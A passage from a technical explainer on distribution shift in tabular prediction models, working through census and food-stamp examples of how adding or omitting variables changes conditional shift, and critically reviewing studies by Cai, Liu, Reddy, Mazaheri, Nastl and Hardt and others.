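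The conditions do not require developers to measure every hidden cause. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) considers drift caused by a change in one confounder while all other mechanisms stay fixed. For a given value of that confounder, the effect of setting the features is the same before and after the drift, even if other causes remain unobserved. The variable to look for is the one whose distribution has changed, which may not be the one with the largest effect on the outcome.

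A model can do without overlap if the hidden variable is a number and its effect follows a simple curve, because the model can then extrapolate to values absent from its training data. In Reddy and colleagues' simulation of a reversed relationship, the hidden confounder barely overlapped between environments. Their linear regression still recovered the correct direction once it received summary statistics of each environment's features, such as the mean and standard deviation. But a straight line could describe their simulated relationship, and this kind of extrapolation doesn't work between categories such as the Delta and Omicron variants. Several methods for hidden confounders explicitly assume overlap.

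### Turning a changed rule into a stable one

A column with each state's income limit would meet all four conditions in data from enough states, but the learning algorithm would still have to work out the cut-off in dollars for each limit and household size. The 48 contiguous states use six limits, so households of one to eight people have 48 different cut-offs, and USDA updates them every October.

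Dividing a household's gross income by the limit for its state, size and year replaces all 48 with one, much as subtracting the local limit did in the two-state example. The family with $3,300 a month has a ratio of 1.11 in Ohio, where it fails the test, and 0.72 in West Virginia, where it passes. Ratios vary among households within Ohio, and West Virginia's fall in the same range, so the recoding creates the overlap that the raw limit lacked. If USDA's proposal lowers West Virginia's limit to 130%, the family's ratio there becomes 1.11 and the prediction changes without retraining.

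Somebody has to know the rule to do this. Among Ohio households of the same size in the same year, the limit is constant, so dividing every income by it does not change their order. A model that used the ratio would be no more accurate on those households than one that used income in dollars. Developers who chose features by their accuracy in Ohio would have no reason to prefer the ratio, and they could add a hundred more facts about each household without discovering it.

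The ratio of income to the state's limit is also only part of the rule. Two more working families of three each have $900 in housing costs and no childcare. The Ohio family earns $2,860 and the West Virginia family earns $4,400, so both are at 97% of their limit. USDA's formula gives the Ohio family $186 a month. It gives the West Virginia family nothing, because 30% of that family's $3,303 net income is more than the $808 maximum benefit. Adding the benefit that the formula would pay as a second feature solves this problem, because the formula is the same in all 48 states and does not change when a state raises its limit.

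Ohio's data would not show that the second feature is needed either. For a family of three living on wages, any income below Ohio's limit leaves a positive benefit, so the training data would contain no such family that passed the income test and got nothing. The two features would also miss the 2025 changes to work requirements, which altered the form of the rule and not just a number in it. The features also predict eligibility, whereas survey data record who receives food stamps. Families have to apply, and each state has its own form and process.

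### How a shift decomposition reports a variable without overlap

A shift decomposition can make a variable without overlap look like a successful explanation. Suppose a group of families have the same recorded features, including an income of $3,300, and would all qualify under a 200% limit but not under a 130% limit. Every source family lives in a state with a 130% limit. In the target, half live in 130% states and half in 200% states. The model predicts "not eligible" for all of them, which is correct for every source family and wrong for half of the target families.

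If the analyst uses only the recorded features, all 50 points of the loss fall in the conditional step. Adding the state's limit to the decomposition restricts the shared population to families that exist in both environments, which are those in 130% states. The model is right about these families whichever environment supplies the outcomes, so the conditional step drops to zero. The whole loss then falls in the last step, from the shared population to the target, because that step adds the families in 200% states.

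| Population | Outcomes | Error, recorded features only | Error, with the limit added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | source | 0% | 0% |
| Shared | source | 0% | 0% |
| Shared | target | 50% | 0% |
| Target | target | 50% | 50% |

The loss has moved from the conditional term to the covariate term, and the model is still wrong about half of the target. Retraining it with the limit as a feature would not help, because the limit is the same in every source row. Adding the variable in the degree example also moved the loss to the covariate steps, but retraining could remove that loss because the source included graduates. A conditional term of zero after adding a variable is therefore weak evidence unless the retrained model also does better in the target.

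If the analyst adds a tag for the environment instead of the limit, every weight is zero and the shared population is empty. An imperfect auxiliary classifier will still give some cases small positive weights, so the software may print three terms, but they will depend on the few cases whose origin the classifier predicted with the least confidence.

For a loss in the last step, Cai and colleagues propose collecting the kind of cases that the source lacked. If the missing variable is the income limit, a model can learn about that limit from labelled families in any of the 27 states with a 200% limit. If it is only the state's name, the new cases have to come from West Virginia, as they would if developers believed that the rule had changed.

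## Experiments that add a missing variable

Developers can test a claim about a particular missing variable by adding it to the features, retraining the model on the source data and measuring its accuracy in the target again. Cai and colleagues added education to a model of employment, and Liu and colleagues added the ability to speak English to a model of income. Both teams used 2018 records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and measured conditional shift with Cai and colleagues' decomposition. Namkoong worked on both experiments, so they are not independent.

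Neither team had to collect new data, because the Census Bureau had already asked about education and English. Both are individual traits that vary within every state, and missing variables of this kind are the easiest to add.

### Education, from West Virginia to Maryland

Cai and colleagues' model predicts whether a person has a job from census features such as marital status, citizenship, military service and whether the person has recently moved. They removed education, which would normally be included as three yes-or-no features for finishing high school, college and a postgraduate degree. They chose it because it affects employment and because people in Maryland tend to have more education than people in West Virginia. They then proceeded as if they did not know what was missing.

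Cai and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees. They limited each tree to two yes-or-no questions in a row, so it could divide people into at most four groups. The model predicted correctly for 70% of people in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% in Maryland. They split this drop in accuracy into three steps and estimated the standard error of each step in three ways.

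| Step | Added error (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia's features to shared features | 0.78 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| West Virginia's outcomes to Maryland's | 6.29 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Shared features to Maryland's features | 1.35 | 0.7 to 0.9 |

The outcome step makes up about three quarters of the total and is more than five standard errors from zero. Each of the other two steps is within two standard errors of zero, so the data are compatible with no loss from covariate shift. Cai and colleagues then added education back as an input, retrained the model on West Virginia, and found that its predictions were correct for 70% of people in Maryland.

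Because the researchers created the omission themselves, the experiment can't show how often missing variables cause conditional shifts in practice. The census records are real, though, and adding education would have helped much less if a degree improved a person's chance of a job in West Virginia but not in Maryland. The result is therefore evidence that education and employment are related similarly in these two neighbouring states.

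This result is weaker evidence that the conditional shift disappeared. Cai and colleagues write that the new model performs well in both states, but they give its accuracy only for Maryland, and they did not repeat the decomposition with education included. They also note that education improves accuracy overall. If accuracy in West Virginia rose from 70% to 76%, the model would still be six points less accurate in Maryland. Maryland's gain of about nine points exceeds the 6.29 points of the outcome step, so at least part of it probably came from education being a useful predictor in any state.

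The size of the effect is also hard to generalise because the model is very simple. Occupation, age and family circumstances carry some information about a person's education, but a forest of two-question trees can use little of it. A more flexible model might have lost less performance without the education variable and gained less when it was added.

### English, from California to Puerto Rico

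Liu and colleagues used an existing benchmark task instead of deliberately leaving out a variable. The task is to predict whether a worker earns more than $50,000 a year, using nine features that include age, sex, education, occupation and weekly hours. They trained models on 20,000 Californians and applied them to Puerto Rico, where most people speak Spanish.

The main model used XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. It predicted correctly for 81.7% of workers in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico, and conditional shift accounted for 89% of the 10.3-point drop. Covariate shift was small, at least in sex and race. White workers make up 62% of the California records and 67% of the Puerto Rico records, and the split between men and women is similar in both.

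These accuracies come from the first version of the paper (July 2023). Liu and colleagues' conference version reports 81.4% and 71.8%, a difference of 9.6 points, but still gives the drop as 10.3 points.

To find out where the outcomes differed most, Liu and colleagues searched for the most affected group in four steps.

1. They reweighted the Californian and Puerto Rican samples to resemble the shared population.
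2. They trained one model on the reweighted Californian outcomes and another on the reweighted Puerto Rican outcomes.
3. For each person, they calculated the gap between the two models' predictions.
4. They trained a shallow decision tree to predict that gap, and read off the questions that led to the group with the largest one.

The search with XGBoost returned women aged 31 or over with at least a college education who worked roughly 35 to 49 hours a week in management, business, finance, law, education or entertainment. Liu and colleagues reasoned that these jobs require communication, so a language barrier could affect earnings. The benchmark did not include English proficiency, so they went back to the Census Bureau's database and added it.

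With English among the features, XGBoost's accuracy was 81.8% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico. The drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, and Liu and colleagues found that most of the reduction was in the conditional part. The 8.3-point gain in Puerto Rico is unlikely to be due to chance. When they fitted ten XGBoost models without English, the standard deviation of accuracy there was only 0.6 points.

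Adding the English variable raised accuracy in California by only 0.1 points, so it behaved more like a missing variable that differs between the two places than like a generally useful predictor. As with the income ratio in the food-stamp example, developers with only source data would have had almost no reason to include it.

The improvement appeared in all 22 algorithms that Liu and colleagues tested, each with 200 settings. The missing-variable view predicts this, but the 22 results are not independent. All of them use the same records, eleven of the algorithms are built on XGBoost, and five more are built on the same kind of neural network.

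### Whether English explains the drop

Liu and colleagues chose English after seeing outcomes from Puerto Rico. But they trained the new model only on Californians, so it could not memorise the Puerto Rican answers, and they report trying only one variable. A bigger problem is that the search would probably have returned a similar group even if language had nothing to do with the drop.

Only 10.6% of the Puerto Rican workers earn more than $50,000, compared with 41.1% of the Californians. If every worker's chance of earning that much were one-fifth as high in Puerto Rico as in California, managers with a 70% chance in California would have a 14% chance in Puerto Rico, a gap of 56 percentage points. Cleaners with a 5% chance in California would have a 1% chance in Puerto Rico, a gap of 4 points. A search for the largest gap therefore tends to find the best-paid workers, who are often graduates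 working full time as managers or lawyers.

When Liu and colleagues ran the search with a neural network instead, it returned college-educated older women who worked more than about 35 hours a week, with no condition on occupation. That description gives less reason to consider language as the missing variable.

Language may also be an incomplete explanation, because English may affect income differently in California and Puerto Rico. Most well-paid jobs in California require English, so limited English can keep people out of them. A teacher in Puerto Rico usually teaches in Spanish, so limited English may reduce her income much less. If so, a model that learned the effect of English in California would apply the wrong effect in Puerto Rico.

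The survey asks how well people speak English only if they speak another language at home, with four answers from "very well" to "not at all", and leaves the column blank for everyone else. A model given the raw column would therefore also get information on who speaks only English at home, which is common in California and rare in Puerto Rico. The column still doesn't identify Puerto Ricans as a source-or-target tag would, because millions of Californians speak Spanish or another language at home. Overlap is therefore reasonably good across the whole workforce, but probably much weaker among Californian lawyers and managers with limited English.

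A comparison with a trivial rule suggests that English left much of the difference unexplained. Liu and colleagues report that 89.4% of Puerto Rican workers in the data earn less than the $50,000 cut-off, so predicting "below $50,000" for everyone would be 9.7 points more accurate than the model with English and 18 points more accurate than the model without it. The model without English was wrong about 28.6% of workers. At most 10.6 points of that error can be high earners it missed, so at least 18 points were workers it wrongly predicted would earn more than $50,000.

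Liu and colleagues' accuracies do not support their suggestion that income given the features and English "remains similar" in California and Puerto Rico. If the chance of a high income given these variables were the same in both places, a model that had learned it correctly would be at least as accurate in Puerto Rico as any trivial answer. The model with English is less accurate there than a trivial answer. Either the chance still differs between the two places, or the model learned it badly for the kinds of workers who are common in Puerto Rico and rare among the 20,000 Californians it was trained on.

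The best XGBoost model for Puerto Rico would be wrong about at most 10.6% of workers, since it could always give the trivial answer. The Californian model's relative regret is therefore at least 170% without the English variable and at least 92% with it.

Adding a variable can nearly remove a drop in accuracy, and remove the conditional step entirely, even though the rule still differs between places. In an invented example, a group of workers differ only in their English and where they live. At every level of English, a worker's chance of earning more than $50,000 is 25 percentage points lower in Puerto Rico than in California.

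| | Fluent in English | Limited English |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group in California | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the group in Puerto Rico | 20% | 80% |
| Earn more than $50,000 in California | 60% | 30% |
| Earn more than $50,000 in Puerto Rico | 35% | 5% |
| Californian model's answer, given English | above | below |
| Its error in California | 40% | 30% |
| Its error in Puerto Rico | 65% | 5% |

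Without the English variable, the Californian model predicts "above" for everyone, because 54% of the Californian group earn more than $50,000. Only 11% of the Puerto Rican group do, so the model's accuracy falls from 54% in California to 11% in Puerto Rico, and the whole 43-point drop is due to conditional shift. With the variable, accuracy rises from 62% in California to 83% in Puerto Rico.

The conditional step also becomes zero, because half of the shared population is fluent, and the 25 extra points of error among fluent workers cancel the 25 fewer among the rest. The model appears to transfer perfectly, although the rule has changed by 25 points for every worker. Always answering "below" would be right 89% of the time, and this is the only one of these figures that reveals the problem.

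English explains part of the difference in this example. If the Californian rule had applied in Puerto Rico, the island's different mix of English speakers would have reduced the share of high earners from 54% to 36%. The changed rule accounts for the remaining fall to 11%. The real data could divide similarly, but the accuracies Liu and colleagues published are not enough to calculate the split. Comparing incomes in the two places among workers who gave the same answer to the English question would come closer to separating the two effects, because it would show whether fluent Puerto Ricans earn as much as fluent Californians in the same jobs.

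In the paper, Liu and colleagues call the study "a (heuristic) vignette" that is not meant as rigorous scientific analysis, and write that the missing English feature "may be one cause" of the conditional shift. Namkoong's slides omit this qualification and present both this experiment and the one in Maryland as conditional shift "because of missing covariate".

### South Dakota

Liu and colleagues repeated the test in South Dakota, where the Californian model lost 9.9 points of accuracy, almost as much as in Puerto Rico. Conditional shift accounted for 65% of the loss, or about 6.4 points. Covariate shift was probably larger there because the workforce is less like California's, with about 90% of workers recorded as white. Adding the English variable did not significantly improve the model.

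The missing-variable view predicts this result for a state where few people have trouble with English. Given this and the tiny gain in California, adding English ability is unlikely to improve income models everywhere. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should choose new features for a particular target.

The 6.4 points of conditional shift in South Dakota are unexplained. Whatever lowers accuracy there could also lower it in Puerto Rico, in which case some of its effect there has been wrongly attributed to English. One possible cause is the general level of pay. Liu and colleagues mention that the economy, job market and cost of living in both places differ considerably from California's, yet the $50,000 cut-off is the same everywhere. In the South Dakota data, 27% of workers earn more than that, compared with 41.1% in California.

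Pay levels would be harder to add than English, because a single figure for each state would not vary within the Californian data. Figures for smaller areas could work, since wages and prices vary widely within California, and some inland counties may have levels similar to those in South Dakota. If a local measure of pay reduced the loss in South Dakota, the next step would be to add it in Puerto Rico too and see how much of the gain from English remained.

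The experiment also covers only two of the places where the Californian model does badly, South Dakota and Puerto Rico. The documentation for the benchmark's code, *WhyShift* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), lists 14 targets out of 50 where a model trained on California lost more than five points. Conditional shift accounted for more than half of the loss in 13 of them. English fits one of these 13 cases well and fails in another, and the experiment gives no evidence about what was missing in the other eleven. The package includes the decomposition and the group search, so other researchers could run the same procedure on those.

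### New columns without new information

In both experiments, the retrained model received an extra column and its accuracy in the target rose. The rise alone does not prove that the column contained a missing cause, because columns with no new information can also improve a model's performance in a new place.

For comparison, *CAFE* (2026) uses the same kind of census data to test methods that automatically create features by combining existing columns, for example by multiplying or dividing them, without measuring any new variables. The researchers trained models of income and employment on California and tested them on Texas and Ohio, and also trained models on 2014 data and tested them on 2018 data. Their own method, which uses assumptions about causal structure to choose which columns to combine, kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its performance on the source data. Models with the original columns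 kept 82.3% to 86.8%.

A column that recombines existing features can help, as dividing income by the local limit did in the food-stamp example. Liu and colleagues instead took English proficiency from outside the benchmark's nine features. Their experiment would be easier to interpret if they had also added a column of similar size with no information about language, or one that identified Spanish-speaking households without recording how well anyone spoke English. If the second column had brought the same gain, proficiency itself would be an unlikely explanation.

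Adding columns can also make a model perform worse. An earlier feature generator called GRFG, which picks combinations by their correlation with the outcome, kept only 49.0% to 77.9% of its source performance in the same tests. In Texas and in the shift from 2014 to 2018, its models did worse than models that used only the original columns.

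## When an added variable shrinks the shift and when it enlarges it

Adding English proficiency shrank the conditional shift between California and Puerto Rico. Another variable could have enlarged it, and some variables create a conditional shift where there was none. An exact condition from information theory determines which of these happens.

The *mutual information* between two variables is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero only if they are independent, and if either is a yes-or-no outcome, it can't exceed one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

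Let E be the environment a case comes from. The conditional shift is I(Y;E|X), the mutual information between outcome and environment among cases with the same features, averaged over the features. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) uses this measure and shows that the total dataset shift is the sum of a covariate part and a conditional part, I(X;E) + I(Y;E|X). Gains for some people cannot cancel losses for others in I(Y;E|X), as they can in the outcome step of a shift decomposition.

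In the degree example, with equal numbers of people from source and target, the uncertainty about whether someone has a job is 0.9928 bits. Knowing whether the person is from source or target reduces it to 0.9634 bits on average. The conditional shift is the difference, 0.0294 bits.

### The chain-rule condition

Let Z be a variable that developers might add. There are two ways to count the information that Z and E together carry about the outcome. One starts with the environment and the other with Z:

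I(Y; Z, E | X) = I(Y;E|X) + I(Y;Z|X,E)

I(Y; Z, E | X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(Y;E|X,Z)

Both lines are instances of the chain rule of mutual information, and they have the same left-hand side. Equating the right-hand sides and rearranging gives

I(Y;E|X,Z) − I(Y;E|X) = I(Y;Z|X,E) − I(Y;Z|X)

The left side is the change in conditional shift when Z is added to the features. On the right, I(Y;Z|X,E) is the average information Z carries about the outcome within an environment, and I(Y;Z|X) is the information it carries in the pooled records. So the shift shrinks exactly when Z is more informative in the pooled records than within environments. *Causal Information Splitting* (Mazaheri, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) gives an equivalent identity.

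Knowing whether someone has a degree gives 0.191 bits of information about employment in the pooled records and an average of 0.162 bits within each place. The difference of 0.029 bits equals the entire conditional shift, which disappears when degree is added. Degrees are more informative in the pooled records because people in the target are more likely both to have a degree and to have a job.

Developers who have outcomes from two or more environments can estimate both terms before deciding whether to add a variable, but the answer may not hold in a new environment.

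### A consequence of the outcome

Suppose a model has to predict which patients have an infection before the laboratory result arrives. Half of the patients in each of two hospitals are infected, and the recorded features carry no information about which half. On admission, a nurse looks at each patient and ticks a box on the form or leaves it blank. In the source hospital, a tick means that the patient needs a separate room, but in most wards of the target hospital it means that the patient can share one. If a tick is counted as "infected" and a blank as "not infected", the box agrees with the laboratory result for 90% of patients in the source hospital and 20% in the target hospital.

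Without the box there is no conditional shift, and no classifier can be more than 50% accurate in either hospital. Adding the box creates a shift, because a patient whose box is ticked has a 90% chance of infection in the source and a 20% chance in the target. A model trained on the source learns to predict infection when the box is ticked, so it is 90% accurate in the source and 20% accurate in the target.

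In the pooled records, the box agrees with the laboratory 55% of the time and carries 0.0072 bits of information. Within a hospital it carries 0.4045 bits on average. Adding the box therefore raises the conditional shift from zero to 0.3973 bits, the difference between the two.

The nurses' judgement is about as good in both hospitals, and a model trained in the target would reverse the rule and be right for 80% of patients. If some wards in the source also used the box the other way round, a column recording each ward's convention would let a model learn both meanings. Without such a column, the developers would do better to leave the box out.

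Consequences of the outcome can still be good features. If both hospitals used the same convention, the box would raise accuracy to 90% in each. In Nastl and Hardt's *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), the models that did best in new places included consequences among their features. But whether a consequence transfers depends on how people produce and record it, which can differ between hospitals even when the disease is the same.

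### Two causes that offset each other

A variable can enlarge the shift even if it is a real cause of the outcome and everybody records it the same way. Suppose people without a driving licence who live far from any large employer have a 20% chance of having a job. A licence adds 30 percentage points, and so does living near a large employer. In the source, 30% of people have a licence and 70% live near a large employer. In the target, 70% have a licence and 30% live near a large employer. Having a licence is independent of living near a large employer in both the source and the target.

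The employment rate is 20% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 30% = 50% in the source, and the same in the target, so there is no conditional shift as long as the developers have recorded neither variable. Once they record licences, one appears:

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Employed, whole group | 50% | 50% |
| Employed, without a licence | 41% | 29% |
| Employed, with a licence | 71% | 59% |

Among people with the same licence status, those in the target are 12 percentage points less likely to have a job than those in the source, because fewer of them live near an employer. The target's higher share of licence holders had hidden this difference. Recording where people live would remove the shift again, since the rule relating licence status and location to employment is the same in both places.

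Within each place, a licence adds 30 points. In the pooled records it appears to add only 25, because most people with a licence come from the target, where few live near an employer. Licences are therefore less informative in the pooled records, and by the identity, conditional shift increases by about 0.01 bits.

Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but recording licences can enlarge the shift without it. If 35% of people in the target lived near an employer, the overall rates would differ by 1.5 points, and recording licences would widen the gap to 10.5 points at each licence status.

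### A variable with two hidden causes

How often a person visits a doctor may depend on how ill they feel and how far away the clinic is. Suppose that feeling ill predicts a hospital stay next year, that distance has no effect on hospital stays, and that the same share of people feels ill in the source and the target. The source is a city with many clinics, and the target is a rural district where the nearest clinic is a day's journey away.

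Without the visits column, people in both places are equally likely to go to hospital. With it, the model compares city people who visited a doctor with rural people who did. Some of the city people went with a cough, but hardly anyone in the rural district travels for a day unless they feel very ill, so a visit there is a sign of much worse health. A model trained in the city would therefore underestimate the risk for rural visitors. In a causal diagram, the visits column is a *collider*, a variable that two causal arrows point to. Its two causes here, illness and distance from a doctor, are unrelated in the population as a whole but become related among people with the same number of visits.

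Leaving out variables at random does not reliably reduce the shift either. Federici and colleagues describe a case with two features in which dropping one removes the conditional shift and dropping the other can increase it. They conclude that a model has to discard some information to reduce the shift, but that discarding information may also increase it. Training methods that compress the features without using data on environments may therefore make the shift worse.

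### The theorem of Reddy and colleagues

Reddy and colleagues state a theorem under which a whole class of added variables always shrinks the conditional shift. The 2026 conference version, as Abbavaram and colleagues present it, makes these assumptions:

- A continuous hidden confounder U affects both the features X and the outcome Y.
- The environment E is a discrete variable, and environments differ in the distribution of U.
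- The added variables, written X_I, are neither causes nor consequences of the outcome.
- They are *informative*, meaning that they are not independent of Y among cases with the same X.

By the theorem, I(Y;E|X,X_I) < I(Y;E|X), and X_I adds information about the outcome within environments. The second result follows directly from the chain rule if X_I is informative there.

The nurse's box does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem excludes consequences of the outcome. It also excludes causes, such as the licence. Suppose the developers record parking permits instead. In both places, 90% of people with a licence and 10% of those without one have a permit, and a permit has no effect on anybody's chance of a job. The permit is then informative, and it is neither a cause nor a consequence of employment.

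Among people without a permit, the employment rate is 42% in the source and 35% in the target. Among those with a permit, it is 65% in the source and 58% in the target. There was no conditional shift before the developers added the permit variable, and now there is one of about 7 points. The theorem would require the shift to fall below zero, but mutual information cannot be negative.

The other assumptions don't exclude this example. A single continuous U can represent both hidden causes, for instance as a number between 0 and 4 whose whole part stands for one of the four combinations of licence and location. U must also affect the recorded features, but a weak effect on one of them hardly changes the figures. The visits column fits the definition of an informative variable, since U can stand for both illness and distance.

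The error is in one step of the proof that Reddy and colleagues give in the May 2025 version. After deriving the identity above, they argue that Z must be more informative in the pooled records because "conditioning usually reduces mutual information" unless it opens a path through a collider. The environment is not a collider in their diagram, but conditioning can raise mutual information in other ways. In the licence example, the environment affects the two hidden causes in opposite directions, so pooling the two places hides part of a licence's predictive value.

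The inequality does hold in the case that motivates the theorem. If the added variable accounts for everything that makes outcomes differ between environments, as the degree does, the remaining shift is zero. Reddy and colleagues also ran a simulation in which one hidden variable affected a feature, the outcome and several proxies. Each proxy they added lowered both the model's error and the conditional shift. The simulation supports the weaker claim in the abstract of the 2026 version, that informative variables "can mitigate" the problems of hidden confounding.

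Their evidence from real data is harder to interpret. For five learning algorithms, they compared models that used only causal features, those plus arguably causal ones, or all features. Conditional shift fell in 89% to 94% of the steps to a larger set of features. They describe this percentage as the share of cases in which the shift falls when accuracy improves, but their formula counts every fall in shift, whether or not accuracy improved.

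The estimates of conditional shift are also too high. Reddy and colleagues report values between 1.88 and 2.13 for seven of the eight datasets, but the maximum is one bit because the outcomes are yes-or-no. By the chain rule, covariate shift plus conditional shift must equal the shift in the outcome plus the shift in the features given the outcome. For food stamps, the first sum is 2.226 and the second is 0.156. The estimated direction of change might still be correct despite such an error, but it is weak support for a theorem about that direction.

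### Telling helpful proxies from harmful ones

Mazaheri and colleagues use the causes of a variable to decide whether to include it. They consider the difficult case where every direct cause and effect of the outcome is hidden, and all the recorded features are proxies for these hidden variables. Each hidden variable has its own source of variation between environments.

Under their rule, a proxy is helpful if it reflects a hidden cause of the outcome. The environment influences the outcome through that cause, so the better the proxies reveal the cause, the less the environment matters. A proxy is harmful if it reflects a hidden consequence of the outcome that also varies with the environment, as the nurse's box does. Some proxies are ambiguous because they reflect hidden variables of both kinds.

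In a simplified model, each proxy either copies its hidden variable perfectly or shows nothing. If each proxy independently copies the variable half the time, three proxies for a hidden cause all show nothing one time in eight, so they remove seven-eighths of the conditional shift that comes through that cause. Three proxies for an unstable consequence introduce seven-eighths of the shift that recording the consequence itself would introduce.

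To apply the rule, developers have to know which proxies reflect what. Mazaheri and colleagues sort them with source data and a few *seeds*, which are proxies whose type somebody already knows:

1. Split the cases by outcome, for example into high and low earners.
2. Within each group, test which proxies are still correlated with each other.
3. Pass each seed's label, "good" or "bad", to the proxies correlated with it.
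4. Mark any proxy that receives both labels as ambiguous.

The method relies on the fact that, among people with the same outcome, proxies for different causes are correlated, because if one cause is absent, another is more likely to be present. Proxies for different consequences are not correlated among these people, since only the outcome linked them. The method requires that the hidden variables don't directly affect one another and that the proxies don't either. It also needs enough seeds, including at least one for every harmful hidden variable, so somebody must already suspect where the harm could come from.

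Mazaheri and colleagues extract the useful part of the ambiguous proxies instead of discarding them. They train a model to predict a good proxy from the ambiguous ones, separately for each outcome, and use its predictions as new features. They tested this on census records by predicting whether people earned more than $50,000, with training data from 2019 and test data from 2021. Education was the good proxy. Commuting time and enrolment in Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, were ambiguous because, during the pandemic, many people worked from home and Medicaid members could stay enrolled.

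Average accuracy across nine states was 68.8% with all three features, 69.2% with education alone and 69.8% with education and the new features. Adding the two ambiguous features to education raised accuracy from 69.2% to 71.2% in California but lowered it from 71.2% to 69.0% in Texas, so a rule that sorts variables without regard to the target would have been wrong in one of these states.

The licence is a cause, so the rule also wrongly predicts that adding it reduces the shift. Mazaheri and colleagues assume that each hidden variable shifts independently, but licences and locations shifted together.

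Their setting also does not cover changes in the proxy itself, such as a new questionnaire or laboratory machine. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, examine such changes in a simulation where the outcome is the sum of a hidden cause, a recorded cause and noise. The proxy is the hidden cause minus the recorded one, plus its own noise. Each cause and noise term has variance 1. For a model fitted to unshifted data, their equations imply the following squared errors.

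| Change in the target | Recorded cause only | With the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean of the hidden cause rises by 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise in the proxy, standard deviation 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The proxy helps a lot when the hidden cause shifts but does harm when the proxy itself becomes noisier. Unlabelled target records can sometimes reveal which has happened, because extra noise increases the proxy's spread. Zuo and Wang show that this check fails if a shift in the hidden cause and a shift in the proxy change the features in the same way. In the hospital example the features don't change at all, because nurses tick the box for half of the patients in both places.

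### A smaller shift and a more accurate model

Developers usually care about accuracy in the target, and a smaller conditional shift does not guarantee it. In the licence example, adding the licence column enlarges the shift but raises the source model's accuracy from 50% to 62.6% in both places. The model predicts "employed" for people with a licence and "not employed" for everybody else, and the 12-point shift doesn't move either group across the 50% threshold. Adding location removes the shift but leaves accuracy at 62.6%.

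Adding the hospital box can also raise accuracy while creating a shift. If the box agreed with the laboratory for 60% of patients in the target instead of 20%, adding it would raise the conditional shift from zero to 0.091 bits and accuracy in the target from 50% to 60%. A hospital that used the model's probabilities would still be worse off, because the model would report 90% or 10% when the true figures were 60% and 40%. Its expected squared error would be 0.33, compared with 0.25 for a model that always reported 50%.

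The opposite can happen too. Suppose that people with a vocational certificate have a 70% chance of having a job in both places, while people without one have a 40% chance in the source and a 60% chance in the target. Half the people in the source and 80% of those in the target have a certificate. Without the certificate column, the source model predicts "employed" for everyone and is 68% accurate in the target. With it, the model predicts "not employed" for people without a certificate, most of whom have jobs in the target, and accuracy falls to 64%. Adding the column shrinks the conditional shift on average, but the remaining shift, among people without a certificate, crosses the 50% threshold where the prediction changes.

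| Added variable | Shift before (bits) | Shift after (bits) | Target accuracy before | Target accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 0.029 | 0 | 35% | 77% |
| Box, 20% agreement in the target | 0 | 0.397 | 50% | 20% |
| Box, 60% agreement in the target | 0 | 0.091 | 50% | 60% |
| Licence | 0 | 0.010 | 50% | 62.6% |
| Certificate | 0.013 | 0.008 | 68% | 64% |

Adding a variable can't lower accuracy in the target if the variable removes the conditional shift completely, the source and target overlap on every combination of features, and the model has learned the source's rule correctly. Only covariate shift then remains, and the model has more information than before. Corfield's source-or-target tag also brings I(Y;E|X,Z) to zero, but it leaves no overlap.

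Federici and colleagues prove a related limit. They measure a model's error by how far its probabilities are from the true ones given its features. If half of the cases come from each environment, a model's errors in the source and the target must add up to at least twice the conditional shift. For the box with 20% agreement, that minimum is about 0.79 bits, so a model that fits the source perfectly must have an error of at least that much in the target. But this measure leaves out whatever the features can't predict. A model without the box can have zero error in both hospitals by giving every patient a 50% chance of infection, which doesn't help a doctor decide whom to isolate.

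## What happens across many prediction tasks

The licence and the nurse's box are invented examples. Researchers can test how extra variables affect real models with a benchmark, a collection of prediction tasks on which they run the same methods in the same way. Two teams have done this without collecting new variables. They took datasets with many columns, hid some columns from the model, and compared its accuracy in the source with its accuracy in a target.

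### Sixteen tasks with columns removed

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* covers 16 classification tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen come from TableShift, a 2023 benchmark by Gardner, Popović and Schmidt. The type of environment varies by task. In the diabetes task, the environments are racial groups within one health survey rather than places.

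Nastl and Hardt sorted the columns of each dataset by their likely relationship to the outcome, using published research and the advice of a medical practitioner. They called a column *causal* only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. For diabetes, these columns are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. The wider *arguably causal* group adds columns that may affect the outcome, or that may both affect it and be affected by it, such as obesity, diet and exercise. Five of the 16 datasets also contain columns that are clearly consequences of the outcome. For diabetes, these include high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and health insurance, because the cost of treatment encourages people to get cover.

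| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | 28 | 25 | 12 | none |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |
| College ratings | 118 | 34 | 11 | none |

For each group of columns, Nastl and Hardt trained tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift, trying 50 settings per method. They chose the best model by its accuracy on source data alone, as a developer without target labels would have to.

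In all 16 tasks, models using all the features were the most accurate in both source and target, and models using only the causal features were less accurate than those using the arguably causal ones. Accuracy also fell less from source to target with all the features than with the causal ones, up to the error bars. Adding consequences of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in the target. These findings held when Nastl and Hardt reclassified single features.

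The size of the advantage varies by task. In the diabetes task, the best accuracies in the target are between about 82.5% and 83.5% whichever columns the model receives, and always predicting the most common answer does about as well. In the income task, the best accuracies range from about 60% to 80%.

### Why causal features did not win

Suppose the features include every direct cause of the outcome, and the target differs from the source only because something has changed the features. In theory, the model based on the direct causes then has the lowest possible worst-case error when the changes can be arbitrarily extreme.

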